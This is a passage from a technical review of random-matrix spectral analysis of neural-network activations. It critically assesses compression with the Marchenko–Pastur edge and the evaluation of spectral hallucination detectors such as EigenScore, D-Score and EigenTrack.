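The first term is the sampling term of the MP law. The second arises because all the samples pass through the same random weights, which stretch some directions more than others. If the three sizes are equal, the relative variance is 1 for the MP law, 1.54 for the shifted ReLU and 2 for a linear layer. *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) shows that, apart from a correction of rank two, the output has the same limiting spectrum as a linear layer's output plus independent noise.

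In Pennington and Worah's simulations of ten-layer networks, the spectrum after the last layer matched the one predicted for the first layer only when ζ was zero. So an untrained network's activations usually don't follow the MP law, even when its input is pure noise. These results are for simple layers without attention, and a transformer's tokens are not independent inputs, so the formula should not replace the MP law as a baseline for language models.

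### Spectra of trained networks

The spectra of trained networks often decline gradually instead of splitting into a bulk and a few spikes. Ettori's thesis describes the activations of image networks as often heavy-tailed, meaning that large eigenvalues are much more common than in noise. *RMT-KD* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) examined BERT-base, an older transformer that classifies text, and found that most eigenvalues at the embedding layer were near zero and only a few were above the fitted MP edge. Deeper layers had broader spectra, a smoother decline and a larger share of eigenvalues above the edge.

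The MP edge is hard to interpret when the eigenvalues decline gradually. Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and its eigenvalues follow a simple power law, with the kth largest proportional to 1/k. This spectrum has no break. But if a researcher has ten times as many vectors as dimensions and uses the median eigenvalue as σ², the top 221 directions will lie above the edge and count as signal, and the other 547 will count as noise. Using the 40th percentile as σ² gives 266 signal directions, and using the 60th gives 177. The data provide no reason to prefer one of these counts over the others.

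In a short window, a power law also looks much like dependent noise. With 4,096 dimensions, eigenvalues proportional to 1/k have a participation ratio of 48. Thirty independent tokens from this distribution would have nonzero eigenvalues with a relative variance of about 0.62, compared with 0.64 for the meaningless noise with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring tokens. The measured participation ratio is about 18 in both cases, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish correlations between dimensions from correlations between tokens.

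How well the law fits also varies within a single model. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) compared two weight matrices from the same trained vision transformer with the law. One had a fitting error of 0.01, with 99.73% of its eigenvalues inside the bulk, while the other had an error of 0.74, with 73% inside. This result is for weights, not activations, but it is a good reason to check the fit at each layer before relying on it.

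### Better baselines

A baseline should keep the ordinary features of activations and remove only the structure under test. Several procedures do this better than the MP law, although each removes something different.

One is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the vectors, which statisticians call parallel analysis:

1. Centre the activation matrix, so that each column averages zero.
2. Shuffle the values in every column independently, and compute the eigenvalues.
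3. Repeat this 199 times.
4. Compare the largest observed eigenvalue with the 199 largest shuffled ones, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.

If there were no dependence, the chance that the largest observed eigenvalue would exceed all 199 shuffled values is 1 in 200. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's variance and extreme values, and needs no estimate of σ². But it breaks the links between coordinates and between tokens at the same time, so noise that varies smoothly across tokens would still look like structure. One strong direction can also hide weaker ones, because shuffling spreads its variance over the whole baseline spectrum.

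*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses randomised matrices in a related way, but for weights. It compares their spectra with the MP edge plus an allowance for Tracy–Widom fluctuations, and treats eigenvalues clearly beyond that limit as structural outliers. Its justification is that trained weights typically follow a Laplace distribution, which has finite moments. This argument is much stronger for a randomised matrix than for the original, because randomising provides the independence that the law requires.

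Random sign flips multiply each entry of the activation matrix by 1 or −1 with equal probability. This preserves the magnitude of each entry and therefore the length of each token's vector. If one token has a massive activation, it will also dominate the flipped matrices, so its large eigenvalue needs no further explanation. The flips must be independent for each entry. Flipping a whole row leaves HᵀH unchanged and flipping a whole column leaves HHᵀ unchanged, so the baseline would equal the observed spectrum. Reordering the tokens within a window leaves the eigenvalues unchanged for a similar reason. Drawing 30 tokens at random from a long document does change them, and it isolates the effect of tokens being neighbours.

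The MP law itself also has a version for correlated dimensions. If the rows are independent and the true covariance matrix has eigenvalues t₁, …, t_d, the upper edge of the bulk is the smallest value of

z(m) = −1/m + (1/N) Σ tⱼ/(1 + tⱼm)

for m between −1/t_max and 0, where t_max is the largest tⱼ. When every tⱼ equals σ², this gives the usual edge. If half of the 4,096 coordinates had variance 1.8 and half had variance 0.2, the edge for 30 tokens would rise only from 161 to 168. Unequal variances by a factor of nine barely matter here, whereas dependence between tokens raised the top eigenvalue to 402. For short windows, the version of the law that allows for correlated rows is therefore the more useful one. Either version needs estimates of the correlations from separate texts. Estimating them from the text under test would build its structure into the baseline.

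Simulation is usually easier than solving equations for correlated rows. A researcher can measure the average correlation at each distance between tokens in ordinary text, put these values in an N × N matrix R, factor it as LLᵀ, and multiply L by a matrix of independent noise to produce rows with the required correlations. Multiplying on the right by a square root of a typical covariance matrix adds correlations between dimensions. Unlike real tokens, the simulated ones behave the same way at every position. When Lubana and colleagues compared real activations with a similar stationary surrogate, the dimensionality of the real activations grew while the surrogate's stayed nearly constant.

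The last option is to replace the noise baseline with the spectra of outputs known to be correct. This requires several hundred correct answers from the same model, with activations from the same layer and the same number of tokens in each window. The researcher records the median and normal range of each eigenvalue, then measures how far a new answer's eigenvalues depart from them. This baseline already includes the effects of grammar, persistent topics and massive activations.

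| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled coordinates | each coordinate's values | token lengths and all correlations |
| Random sign flips | the size of every entry, token lengths | averages and all correlations |
| Generalised MP law | the correlations put into the formula | all other structure |
| Simulated correlated noise | average correlation at each distance | extreme values, changes with position |
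| Correct outputs of equal length | everything typical of correct output | only what is unusual about the new text |

Correct outputs are the most relevant baseline for a failure detector, because the detector must distinguish bad answers from good ones, not from noise. But this baseline requires labels, and an answer could still differ from it because its topic is unusual. The other baselines are more useful for explaining a difference already found. For example, if correct and incorrect answers have different raw spectra but look the same when each is compared with its own sign-flipped version, the difference probably comes from the lengths of the token vectors.

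### Compressing a network with the MP edge

The best evidence that the MP edge can be useful despite these problems comes from model compression. RMT-KD shrinks a network by removing activation directions whose eigenvalues fall below the edge. It trains the network to a reasonable accuracy, collects activations from one layer on a tenth of the training data, and estimates σ² with the two-step fit described earlier to locate the edge. A fixed linear layer projects the activations onto the remaining directions, and the later layers shrink to match. RMT-KD then trains the smaller network further, both on the task and to match the outputs of the larger network it came from. It repeats this cycle for other layers until the network is small enough or accuracy drops too far.

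On three language classification tasks, this removed 80.9% of BERT-base's parameters and made it up to about 2.9 times faster. A smaller BERT lost 58.8% of its parameters, and the image network ResNet-50 lost 47.7%. Ettori and colleagues report the effect on accuracy inconsistently. They give a loss of 2% in the abstract, a change of no more than two or three percentage points in the main text, and an average gain of 1.8% for BERT-base in the results table.

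This is good evidence that a few high-variance directions are enough for these tasks after retraining, but weaker evidence for the MP law. The eigenvectors above the edge are the leading principal components, so the law only determines how many to keep. Even that number depends on the starting quantile for σ². In Ettori's tests, quantiles below 20% removed less than 30% of the parameters. Quantiles of 40% to 50% removed 60% to 80%, and accuracy fell by one or two points. At higher quantiles, accuracy fell steeply. The RMT-KD paper compares the method with other ways of training small networks, but not with principal component analysis at the same width. That comparison would show whether the edge picks a better number of directions than a simple rule, such as keeping 90% of the variance.

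The experiment doesn't establish that the retained directions are "causal", as Ettori and colleagues call them, because retraining can compensate for the loss of a direction that the original network used. A more direct test would be to delete directions without retraining and compare the damage from deleting those with large eigenvalues and those with small ones.

RMT-KD also provides little evidence about errors. Its activation matrices cover a large sample of training inputs, so their spikes are directions along which inputs differ, such as positive and negative sentiment in film reviews. EigenTrack's spikes come from about 30 consecutive tokens of one answer, so a persistent topic can produce them. The compression experiments also never compare the spectra of correct and incorrect predictions. A network that confidently misclassifies a review may well use the same high-variance directions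 as when it is right, but with the activation on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

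## Spectral scores for factual errors

Researchers have tested several spectral detectors on right and wrong answers. The simplest ones reduce the spectrum to a single number and flag the answer when that number passes a threshold. They need no noise baseline, since the threshold is set from labelled examples. The first of them had a reported AUROC of about 0.8 on factual questions. In later tests with better labels, detectors of this kind mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

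### EigenScore

EigenScore is the detector that Chen and colleagues introduced in INSIDE. It works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Take the activation of each answer's last token at the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates.
4. Compute the 10-by-10 Gram matrix of the results and add 0.001 to each diagonal entry.
5. Average the natural logarithms of the ten eigenvalues.

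Chen and colleagues call the matrix in step 4 a covariance matrix, but a covariance requires subtracting the average over the ten answers, and step 3 subtracts a different average. What the answers have in common therefore remains, so one eigenvalue is large even when the answers are identical. The other nine eigenvalues reflect disagreement between the answers.

Suppose every activation has length 1 after step 3 and the cosine between any two is c. Then, before adding 0.001, one eigenvalue is 1 + 9c and the other nine are 1 − c. The EigenScore is −0.45 when c = 0.5, −3.83 when c = 0.99, and −5.99 when the answers are identical.

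Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the log determinant of a normal distribution's covariance gives its differential entropy, a measure of how widely a continuous distribution is spread. Ten answers cannot span thousands of dimensions, so a normal distribution fitted to them would have an entropy of minus infinity. Adding 0.001 has the same effect as adding a little noise in every direction, which makes the entropy finite. The determinants of the small matrix and the full-sized one then differ only by a constant factor, so the entropy interpretation holds if the activations are roughly normal.

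Each question gets one EigenScore, so if a model gives the right answer seven times and a wrong one three times, all ten answers get the same score.

Chen and colleagues try to catch answers that are wrong in the same way every time. They cap extreme activation values in the second-to-last layer while the model generates its answers, hoping to make it less overconfident. This raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.018 across three detection methods, but the comparison pools all wrong answers, so the gain may not come from the repeated ones.

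The original tests used two LLaMA models and OPT-6.7B on four question-answering datasets. EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.84 when an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference. A simpler baseline, the average word overlap between the sampled answers, scored 0.74 to 0.84. EigenScore beat this baseline by 0.03 to 0.07 on the two datasets with longer answers, but scored slightly below it for both LLaMA models on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words.

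### Hidden Score

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for judging a single answer without sampling others. The method runs the prompt and answer through a model together, stacks the token activations from one layer without centring them, and averages the log eigenvalues of their Gram matrix to get the Hidden Score. A higher score is supposed to mean that a hallucination is more likely. The model that processes the text need not be the one that generated it, so an open model can check the output of a closed one.

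Adding a token to a Gram matrix multiplies the determinant by the squared distance between that token's activation and the space spanned by the earlier activations. The Hidden Score is therefore the average, over tokens, of the log of this squared distance, which measures how much each activation adds that the earlier ones did not contain.

In a model that processes text from left to right, the prompt's activations do not depend on the answer, so the prompt contributes the same amount whether the answer is true or false. If a 900-token prompt precedes a 100-token answer, nine-tenths of the terms in the average depend only on the prompt, and only the remaining tenth can differ between a true answer and a false one.

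The main test used FAVA-Annotation, a collection of language-model texts in which people marked the errors. The percentages Sriramanan and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 334 texts, half of them containing errors. Hidden Score reached an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.58 across the three models used to read the texts. With so few texts, the standard error is about 0.03, so these results are only two or three standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing. EigenScore, which used 20 extra answers from GPT-3, reached 0.59.

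The Attention Score, from the same paper, did much better, reaching 0.68 to 0.72. It averages the log of each token's attention to itself. It is also a log determinant, but of the attention matrix, which is triangular, so it needs no eigenvalue computation.

Sriramanan and colleagues also tested summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked passages that the source documents do not support. When Llama 2 7B processed its own summaries, Hidden Score reached 0.54.

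When the same model read summaries by four others (Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4), Hidden Score ranged from 0.54 to 0.62. The highest figure was for GPT-4, but it seems to be based on only about 54 summaries, which gives a standard error of 0.08. There is no sign here that a model's activations reveal more about its own errors than about another model's.

Their most controlled test used 500 examples from paired texts, with and without errors that a language model had inserted. Hidden Score reached 0.51, which is no better than guessing, while the entropy of Llama 2's output probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77. Because paired texts share a topic and most of their wording, this result suggests that Hidden Score's small advantage on natural texts may come from something other than the errors.

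### D-Score

D-Score, from Raimondi and colleagues, counts the singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, and a high count signals a likely hallucination. Their main theoretical result splits the activation matrix into S, which carries the coherent content of the text, and C, which carries any internal conflict about it. The proposition makes three assumptions:

- The singular directions of C are orthogonal to those of S.
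- The largest singular value of C is no larger than that of S.
- At least q singular values of C are at or above σ₁(S)/τ, where σ₁(S) is the largest singular value of S.

The D-Score of S + C is then at least q higher than that of S. Because S and C do not overlap, the singular values of S + C are those of S and those of C combined. The largest value stays the same, so the cutoff does too, and q new values pass it.

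For example, let S have singular values 10, 6 and 2, and let τ = 4. The cutoff is 2.5 and the count is 2. If C has singular values 4 and 3, the combined list is 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2, and the count rises to 4.

Orthogonality is a strong assumption because it applies to the patterns across tokens as well as to the directions in activation space. Thirty tokens allow only 30 independent patterns, so if the coherent part uses all of them, the only matrix orthogonal to it is the zero matrix.

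Without orthogonality, conflict can lower the score. Suppose S has singular values 10 and 3, and both pass the cutoff of 2.5. If the conflict adds 4 along the leading direction, the largest value becomes 14, the cutoff rises to 3.5, and the count falls from 2 to 1. Raimondi and colleagues present the proposition as a sufficient condition, not a full model of hallucination, which seems right.

Massive activations are a practical problem for D-Score because it uses an uncentred matrix. If the first of 30 activations is 100 times as long as each of the others, only one direction can pass the cutoff when τ is below about 19, so every such text would have a D-Score of 1.

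The table compares D-Score with the two scores from LLM-Check. All values are AUROC.

| Dataset and reading model | Hidden Score | D-Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation, Llama 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| FAVA-Annotation, Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| FAVA-Annotation, Vicuna 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| RAGTruth summaries, Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth summaries, Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.62 | — |
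| RAGTruth summaries, Vicuna 7B | 0.52 | 0.60 | — |

D-Score outperforms Hidden Score in every row. Raimondi and colleagues say D-Score outperforms all the methods they compare, but they leave out the Attention Score, which did better for all three models on FAVA-Annotation. With thresholds that allow about 5% false alarms, D-Score detected only 12% to 18% of the hallucinated texts.

These results also come from the best layer, chosen after the results were seen. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sounder procedure for a centred version of Hidden Score, choosing the layer and threshold on validation data before testing on new samples.

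Raimondi and colleagues tested whether D-Score responds to internal conflict. They asked each model whether a text contained a hallucination and dropped the hallucinated texts that the model failed to flag. If D-Score does respond to conflict, it should perform better on the remaining texts. Its performance rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama 3 but only from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna, and it did not improve for Llama 2.

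They conclude that much of D-Score's error comes from falsehoods the models cannot recognise. The evidence comes almost entirely from one model, and that model's sample size is puzzling. They report 118 texts, but the sample should include all of the roughly 167 texts without errors.

### Labels based on word overlap

The early EigenScore results depended on ROUGE-L, which grades an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference, allowing gaps. The grade combines the fraction of the answer's words that are in this sequence and the fraction of the reference's words that are. An n-word answer that contains a one-word reference gets a grade of 2/(n + 1).

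If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the grade is 2/7, or 0.29. This is below the usual cutoff of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. Chen and colleagues used a stricter cutoff of 0.5, under which only a one- or two-word answer would pass. The wrong date "14 July 1798" gets 0.67 against the reference "14 July 1789" and counts as correct.

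The labels therefore depend partly on answer length. EigenScore and effective rank also tend to rise with length, so when they flag a long answer that ROUGE has wrongly marked as false, it counts as a correct detection. EigenScore's AUROC also depends on the cutoff. It rose from 0.764 to 0.835 on one dataset when Chen and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7.

*The Illusion of Progress* retested these scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and three question-answering datasets of about 3,600 to 4,200 questions each. The table gives the average AUROC under both kinds of label. The log determinant is a single-answer score based on LLM-Check, and semantic entropy is a text-based method that groups sampled answers by meaning.

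| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, GPT-4o-mini | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Log determinant | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore and effective rank still carry some information under the better labels, but the log determinant carries almost none. The largest drop for a spectral score was in effective rank, which fell from 0.925 to 0.678 on one dataset with Mistral.

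The paper's headline figure, a 45.9% drop for a detector based on token probabilities, is somewhat exaggerated. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a 31% drop. The 45.9% figure comes from dividing the difference by the final AUROC instead of the original.

To check the grader, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers. GPT-4o-mini's mistakes may make the detectors look slightly worse than they are, because random label errors pull AUROC toward 0.5.

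Results from prompts with five example answers support the explanation based on format. The examples encouraged answers that looked more like the references, and the gap between EigenScore's two AUROCs shrank from 0.077 to 0.014 for Llama and from 0.161 to 0.066 for Mistral. EigenScore's AUROC under GPT-4o-mini's labels also rose, to 0.747 for Llama and 0.694 for Mistral, so its accuracy depends substantially on the prompt.

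### A broader benchmark

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. EigenScore is the only one of the three main spectral scores they included. Its AUROC varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
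| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Summarisation | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The poor results on summaries make sense because a document has many accurate summaries, so ten different ones are not a sign of error. Disagreement among answers to a mathematics problem is a stronger sign of error, since the problem usually has one right answer.

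Word overlap between sampled answers did at least as well as EigenScore on question answering and mathematics with all four models, whereas EigenScore had done better in most of the original INSIDE comparison. This weakens the case that disagreement between answers can be detected in activations when it can't be detected in the text. On code, EigenScore did better than word overlap with three of the four models. Classifiers trained on activations often did better than either method.

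The benchmark may be a little unfair to EigenScore. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question, while Chen and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving up to about 15. The benchmark also averages the activations of all the answer's tokens by default, but Chen and colleagues got better results from the last token alone.

It is also odd that none of the more than 500 AUROC values in the main table is below 0.50, though many are close to it. If each detector had a fixed direction, some weak ones should have fallen below 0.50 by chance. Perhaps the benchmark reports whichever direction works better on each dataset, in which case the values near 0.50 are slightly inflated and do not show whether errors raised or lowered the score.

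Sampling is also slow. In LLM-Check's timings, methods that sampled 20 answers took more than 75 seconds per text, compared with 2.7 seconds to compute Hidden Score at all 32 layers. Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, avoid sampling by measuring the statistical dependence between the prompt's activations and the answer's. They report an average AUROC about 3% higher than that of the best multi-answer method, in about half the time.

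### Whether errors raise or lower the spread

Hidden Score and D-Score both treat a wider spread of activations as a sign of error. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *D2HScore*. They measure the average distance between an answer's token activations and their centre, average this over all layers, and call the result dispersion, a third meaning of the word. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers had greater dispersion than its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74. The full D2HScore adds a measure of how far important tokens move from layer to layer.

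Part of the disagreement comes from the formulas. The average squared distance from the centre equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix, so dispersion at one layer is roughly the square root of that sum. It does not depend on how the variance is divided among directions, whereas D-Score depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

The table applies the three formulas to two invented spectra, leaving aside the differences in centring.

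| Measure | Text P: 16, 2, 2 | Text Q: 4, 2, 2 | Text flagged as the likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum | 4.5 | 2.8 | Q |
| D-Score with τ = 2 | 1 | 3 | Q |
| Mean log eigenvalue | 1.39 | 0.92 | P |

D-Score and D2HScore give consistent results on these texts, although one uses high spread as its signal and the other uses low dispersion. Both results can be true if errors reduce the variance along the leading direction. Hidden Score is harder to reconcile with D2HScore because both scores rise when the activations grow, but the rise has opposite meanings in the two methods.

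The data also differ. Ding and colleagues used each model's own answers, graded by exact match. Many were worked solutions, and a correct solution may contain more varied steps than a failed one. In FAVA-Annotation and RAGTruth, a single wrong detail can make an otherwise accurate passage count as hallucinated. Hidden Score uses tokens from both the prompt and the answer, while D2HScore uses only the answer's.

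Some of the wrong answers in the D2HScore tests may have been unusually easy to spot. On the reading-comprehension dataset Belebele, dispersion alone reached 0.96 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the model's average token confidence also reached 0.92, possibly because the tests cut answers off at 1,024 tokens and a reasoning model that hadn't finished by then would be marked wrong.

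Yeats and colleagues applied two spectral measures to the same texts, which makes the comparison cleaner. When they cut arithmetic answers short, Hidden Score detected the change with an AUROC of 0.99, while spectral entropy had an AUROC of 0.00 because it changed in the opposite direction. The incoherent answers described earlier had the reverse effect on both measures. Whether a score rises or falls therefore depends on both the formula and the kind of failure.

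When Yeats and colleagues changed only the number in a sentence, both measures rose. For the largest errors, they reached 0.92 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 and 0.56 on history and 0.53 each on counting. This is the best evidence that falsehood itself increases spread, but it is strong only for arithmetic. Ding and colleagues found the opposite using the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested mathematics, so their result probably has more to do with how the model writes out right and wrong solutions than with falsehood itself.

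Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measure how much each token's activation varies across layers and train a classifier on the whole sequence of measurements. This avoids strict assumptions about how activations should change. Training the classifier requires labels, but checking whether a high or low training-free score indicates an error on a new task also requires some.

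## Tracking the spectrum during generation with EigenTrack

EigenTrack, the detector by Ettori and colleagues, recomputes the spectrum as the model writes and can update its score with every token. It is the main detector that applies distances from the MP law to language-model activations. Its AUROC for hallucinations was between 0.82 and 0.94, higher than most results for the single-number scores. But Ettori and colleagues provoked the hallucinations by asking questions that did not match the supplied text, so the detector may have learned to recognise the mismatch instead.

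### From activations to a running score

For each new token, EigenTrack does the following:

1. It joins the token's activations from several layers end to end.
2. It adds the resulting vector to a window of the last N tokens and drops the oldest.
3. It finds the singular values of the window matrix, squares them and divides by N to get the eigenvalues.
4. It reduces the eigenvalues to 22 features.
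5. It passes the features to a small recurrent network, which outputs the probability of a hallucination.

Ettori suggests that when the probability passes a threshold, the system could stop writing, look up a reference text or make its word choices less random.

The theses do not list all 22 features, but those that Ettori names fall into three groups. The first measures the size of the eigenvalues and includes their mean, their median and the sum of the five largest. The second describes the shape of the spectrum by its entropy, its skewness and the ratio of each leading eigenvalue to the next. The third compares the spectrum with noise, using the KL divergence and Wasserstein distance from the MP law and a Tracy–Widom probability for the largest eigenvalue.

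Ettori interprets skewness near zero as a sign of noise, which only works if the code leaves out the zero eigenvalues. The printed formula averages over all d dimensions. A window of 30 noise vectors with 4,096 numbers each has 30 similar nonzero eigenvalues and 4,066 zeros, which gives a skewness of about 12. Over the 30 nonzero eigenvalues alone, it would be about 0.09.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, here a vector of 16 numbers. Ettori and colleagues tried three types. The plain recurrent neural network (RNN) recalculates the whole memory at every step. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) calculates a gate z between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, and Ettori gives the update as

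new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × proposed memory

If z = 0.1 at every step, a GRU keeps 35% of the original value after ten steps, so it can follow slow changes. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a separate memory cell and three gates.

The recurrent network has only a few thousand parameters, and training it leaves the language model unchanged. Ettori trained it on labelled sequences with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001.

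Sources differ on which layers to use. A short version of the EigenTrack paper specifies early layers, while Ettori's two theses, submitted in Milan and Chicago, recommend one layer in every three or four transformer blocks because neighbouring layers have similar spectra. The executive summary of the Milan thesis gives a window length of 30 tokens.

### Results on factual errors

The test material came from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark with passages and questions drawn from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. The models wrote up to 128 tokens per answer at a temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated answers very similar. The table lists AUROC for each type of recurrent network with all 22 features, and for GRUs given only three.

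| Model | RNN | LSTM | GRU | GRU, best three features | GRU, worst three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 1B | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.842 | 0.774 | 0.644 |
| LLaMa 3B | 0.832 | 0.844 | 0.861 | 0.779 | 0.662 |
| LLaMa 7B | 0.853 | 0.872 | 0.894 | 0.789 | 0.698 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.724 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.780 | 0.649 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.842 | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.813 | 0.726 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.687 |
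| LLaVa 7B | 0.902 | 0.934 | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.740 |

The GRU performed best for every model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, ranged from 0.790 to 0.892. If half the answers are hallucinations, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67.

Ettori and colleagues attribute EigenTrack's results partly to tracking the spectrum over time. The GRU's advantage over the plain RNN doesn't establish this, because both networks track the spectrum over time and plain RNNs are harder to train. A more direct test would average each feature over the whole answer and train an ordinary classifier on those averages. If the classifier did as well as the GRU, the order of the windows would not matter.

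They also conclude that larger models have clearer spectral signatures, since AUROC rises by about 0.05 from LLaMa 1B to LLaMa 7B. But Meta released its 7B models in 2023 and its 1B and 3B models in 2024, so the models compared probably differ in generation as well as size. LLaVa, which had the highest score, processes both images and text, and its test used photographs from the Flickr8k dataset. The short paper says the photographs replaced the passages, while the theses say the test used both.

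### Comparison with LapEigvals and HaloScope

Ettori and colleagues compared EigenTrack with four other detectors on the LLaMa models.

| Detector | LLaMa 1B | LLaMa 3B | LLaMa 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack (GRU) | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| LapEigvals | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.871 |
| HaloScope | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
| INSIDE | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.809 |

LapEigvals is also a spectral method, but it uses attention instead of activations. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats tokens as points in a network and the attention between them as weighted links. For each attention head, which calculates its own set of attention weights, the method forms the Laplacian matrix L = D − A. A holds the attention weights, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the average attention each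 token receives from itself and later tokens.

Because no token attends to later ones, L is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each eigenvalue is therefore the average attention a token receives minus its attention to itself. Suppose the first of three tokens has an attention weight of 1 on itself and receives 0.6 and 0.5 from the other two. Its eigenvalue is (1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 − 1 = −0.3.

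LapEigvals takes up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, which makes 102,400 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. It uses principal component analysis to compress these to 512 values, which it passes to logistic regression, a linear classifier.

HaloScope trains a classifier on activations from unlabelled answers, and SelfCheckGPT compares the text of several sampled answers. LapEigvals is the closest to EigenTrack because both learn from labelled examples. INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT do not train on labels. If they also sampled at a temperature of 0.2, they would have had little disagreement between answers to measure.

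EigenTrack leads LapEigvals by 0.023 AUROC on LLaMa 7B, but Ettori and colleagues report no error bars. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.89 would be about 0.023 with 100 hallucinated and 100 factual test answers, and about 0.007 with 1,000 of each. EigenTrack's lead over LapEigvals shrinks from 0.057 on the 1B model to 0.042 on the 3B model and 0.023 on the 7B model, although Ettori says that EigenTrack's advantage widens with model size.

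Binkowski and colleagues also tested their classifier on questions from a different source than its training data. With Llama 3.1 8B, LapEigvals reached 0.874 on HaluEval after training on HaluEval, but 0.790 after training on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. On TriviaQA, the equivalent figures were 0.889 and 0.786. EigenTrack's results for factual errors all come from the HaluEval pipeline, so they do not show whether its performance would drop similarly.

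### Window length and response length

Ettori and colleagues found that shorter windows gave higher AUROC but took longer to process, and they recommend 25 to 50 tokens. According to Ettori, processing in this range took less than 10 milliseconds and AUROC exceeded 0.85 for most models. The Chicago thesis gives 0.88 instead of 0.85. According to both theses, this test used a fifth of the data. Both show curves for all seven models, while the longer version of the paper reports the test only for LLaMa 3B.

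Ettori and colleagues say that processing takes longer with shorter windows because there are more of them, but this explanation is puzzling. If the window moves forward one token at a time, a 128-token answer contains 104 full windows of 25 tokens and 79 of 50. Computing a Gram matrix for the longer window takes about four times as many multiplications, so the total number of multiplications should roughly triple with the longer window. The reported pattern makes more sense if the windows barely overlap, or if the fixed overhead for each window takes more time than the matrix calculation.

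The window length matters for the claim that EigenTrack gives early warnings. In the response-length test, AUROC began near 0.5, improved most between 8 and 16 tokens, and changed little after about 32. A window of 30 answer tokens is not full by token 16, so to produce a useful score by then, the detector must use partly filled windows or include tokens from the prompt.

Each label applies to a whole answer and does not mark where the error is, so the results do not establish Ettori and colleagues' conclusion that the signal appears well before the error. HotpotQA answers are often a name or a date, so the false statement may already be complete after eight tokens. To establish an early warning, someone would have to mark the first false word in each answer and measure AUROC using only the tokens before it.

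### What the Marchenko–Pastur features contribute

No version of the paper or thesis reports results for the full model with only the MP features removed. The evidence that these features matter comes from a test of small feature sets and from an attribution method.

Ettori and colleagues trained classifiers on all 1,540 sets of three features that can be chosen from the 22. On LLaMa 7B, the best set reached 0.789 and the worst 0.698. They report that KL divergence from the MP law, leading eigenvalues, some of the gaps, and the mean or sum of the eigenvalues appeared repeatedly in the best sets.

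EigenTrack also states that excluding the MP features lowers AUROC to about 0.69. That figure appears to come from the worst set of three features, so it does not show how the full model would perform without its MP features. The AUROC of the best set of three without an MP distance would be relevant, but the paper does not report it.

The three-feature results also conflict with the paper's conclusion that a small set of features is sufficient. The best combination of three scores 0.105 below the full set on LLaMa 7B, and even that score is raised by choosing the best of 1,540 combinations. The worst combinations still score 0.64 to 0.74 across the seven models, so the two classes of answer seem to differ in many properties of the spectrum, including some unrelated to the MP law.

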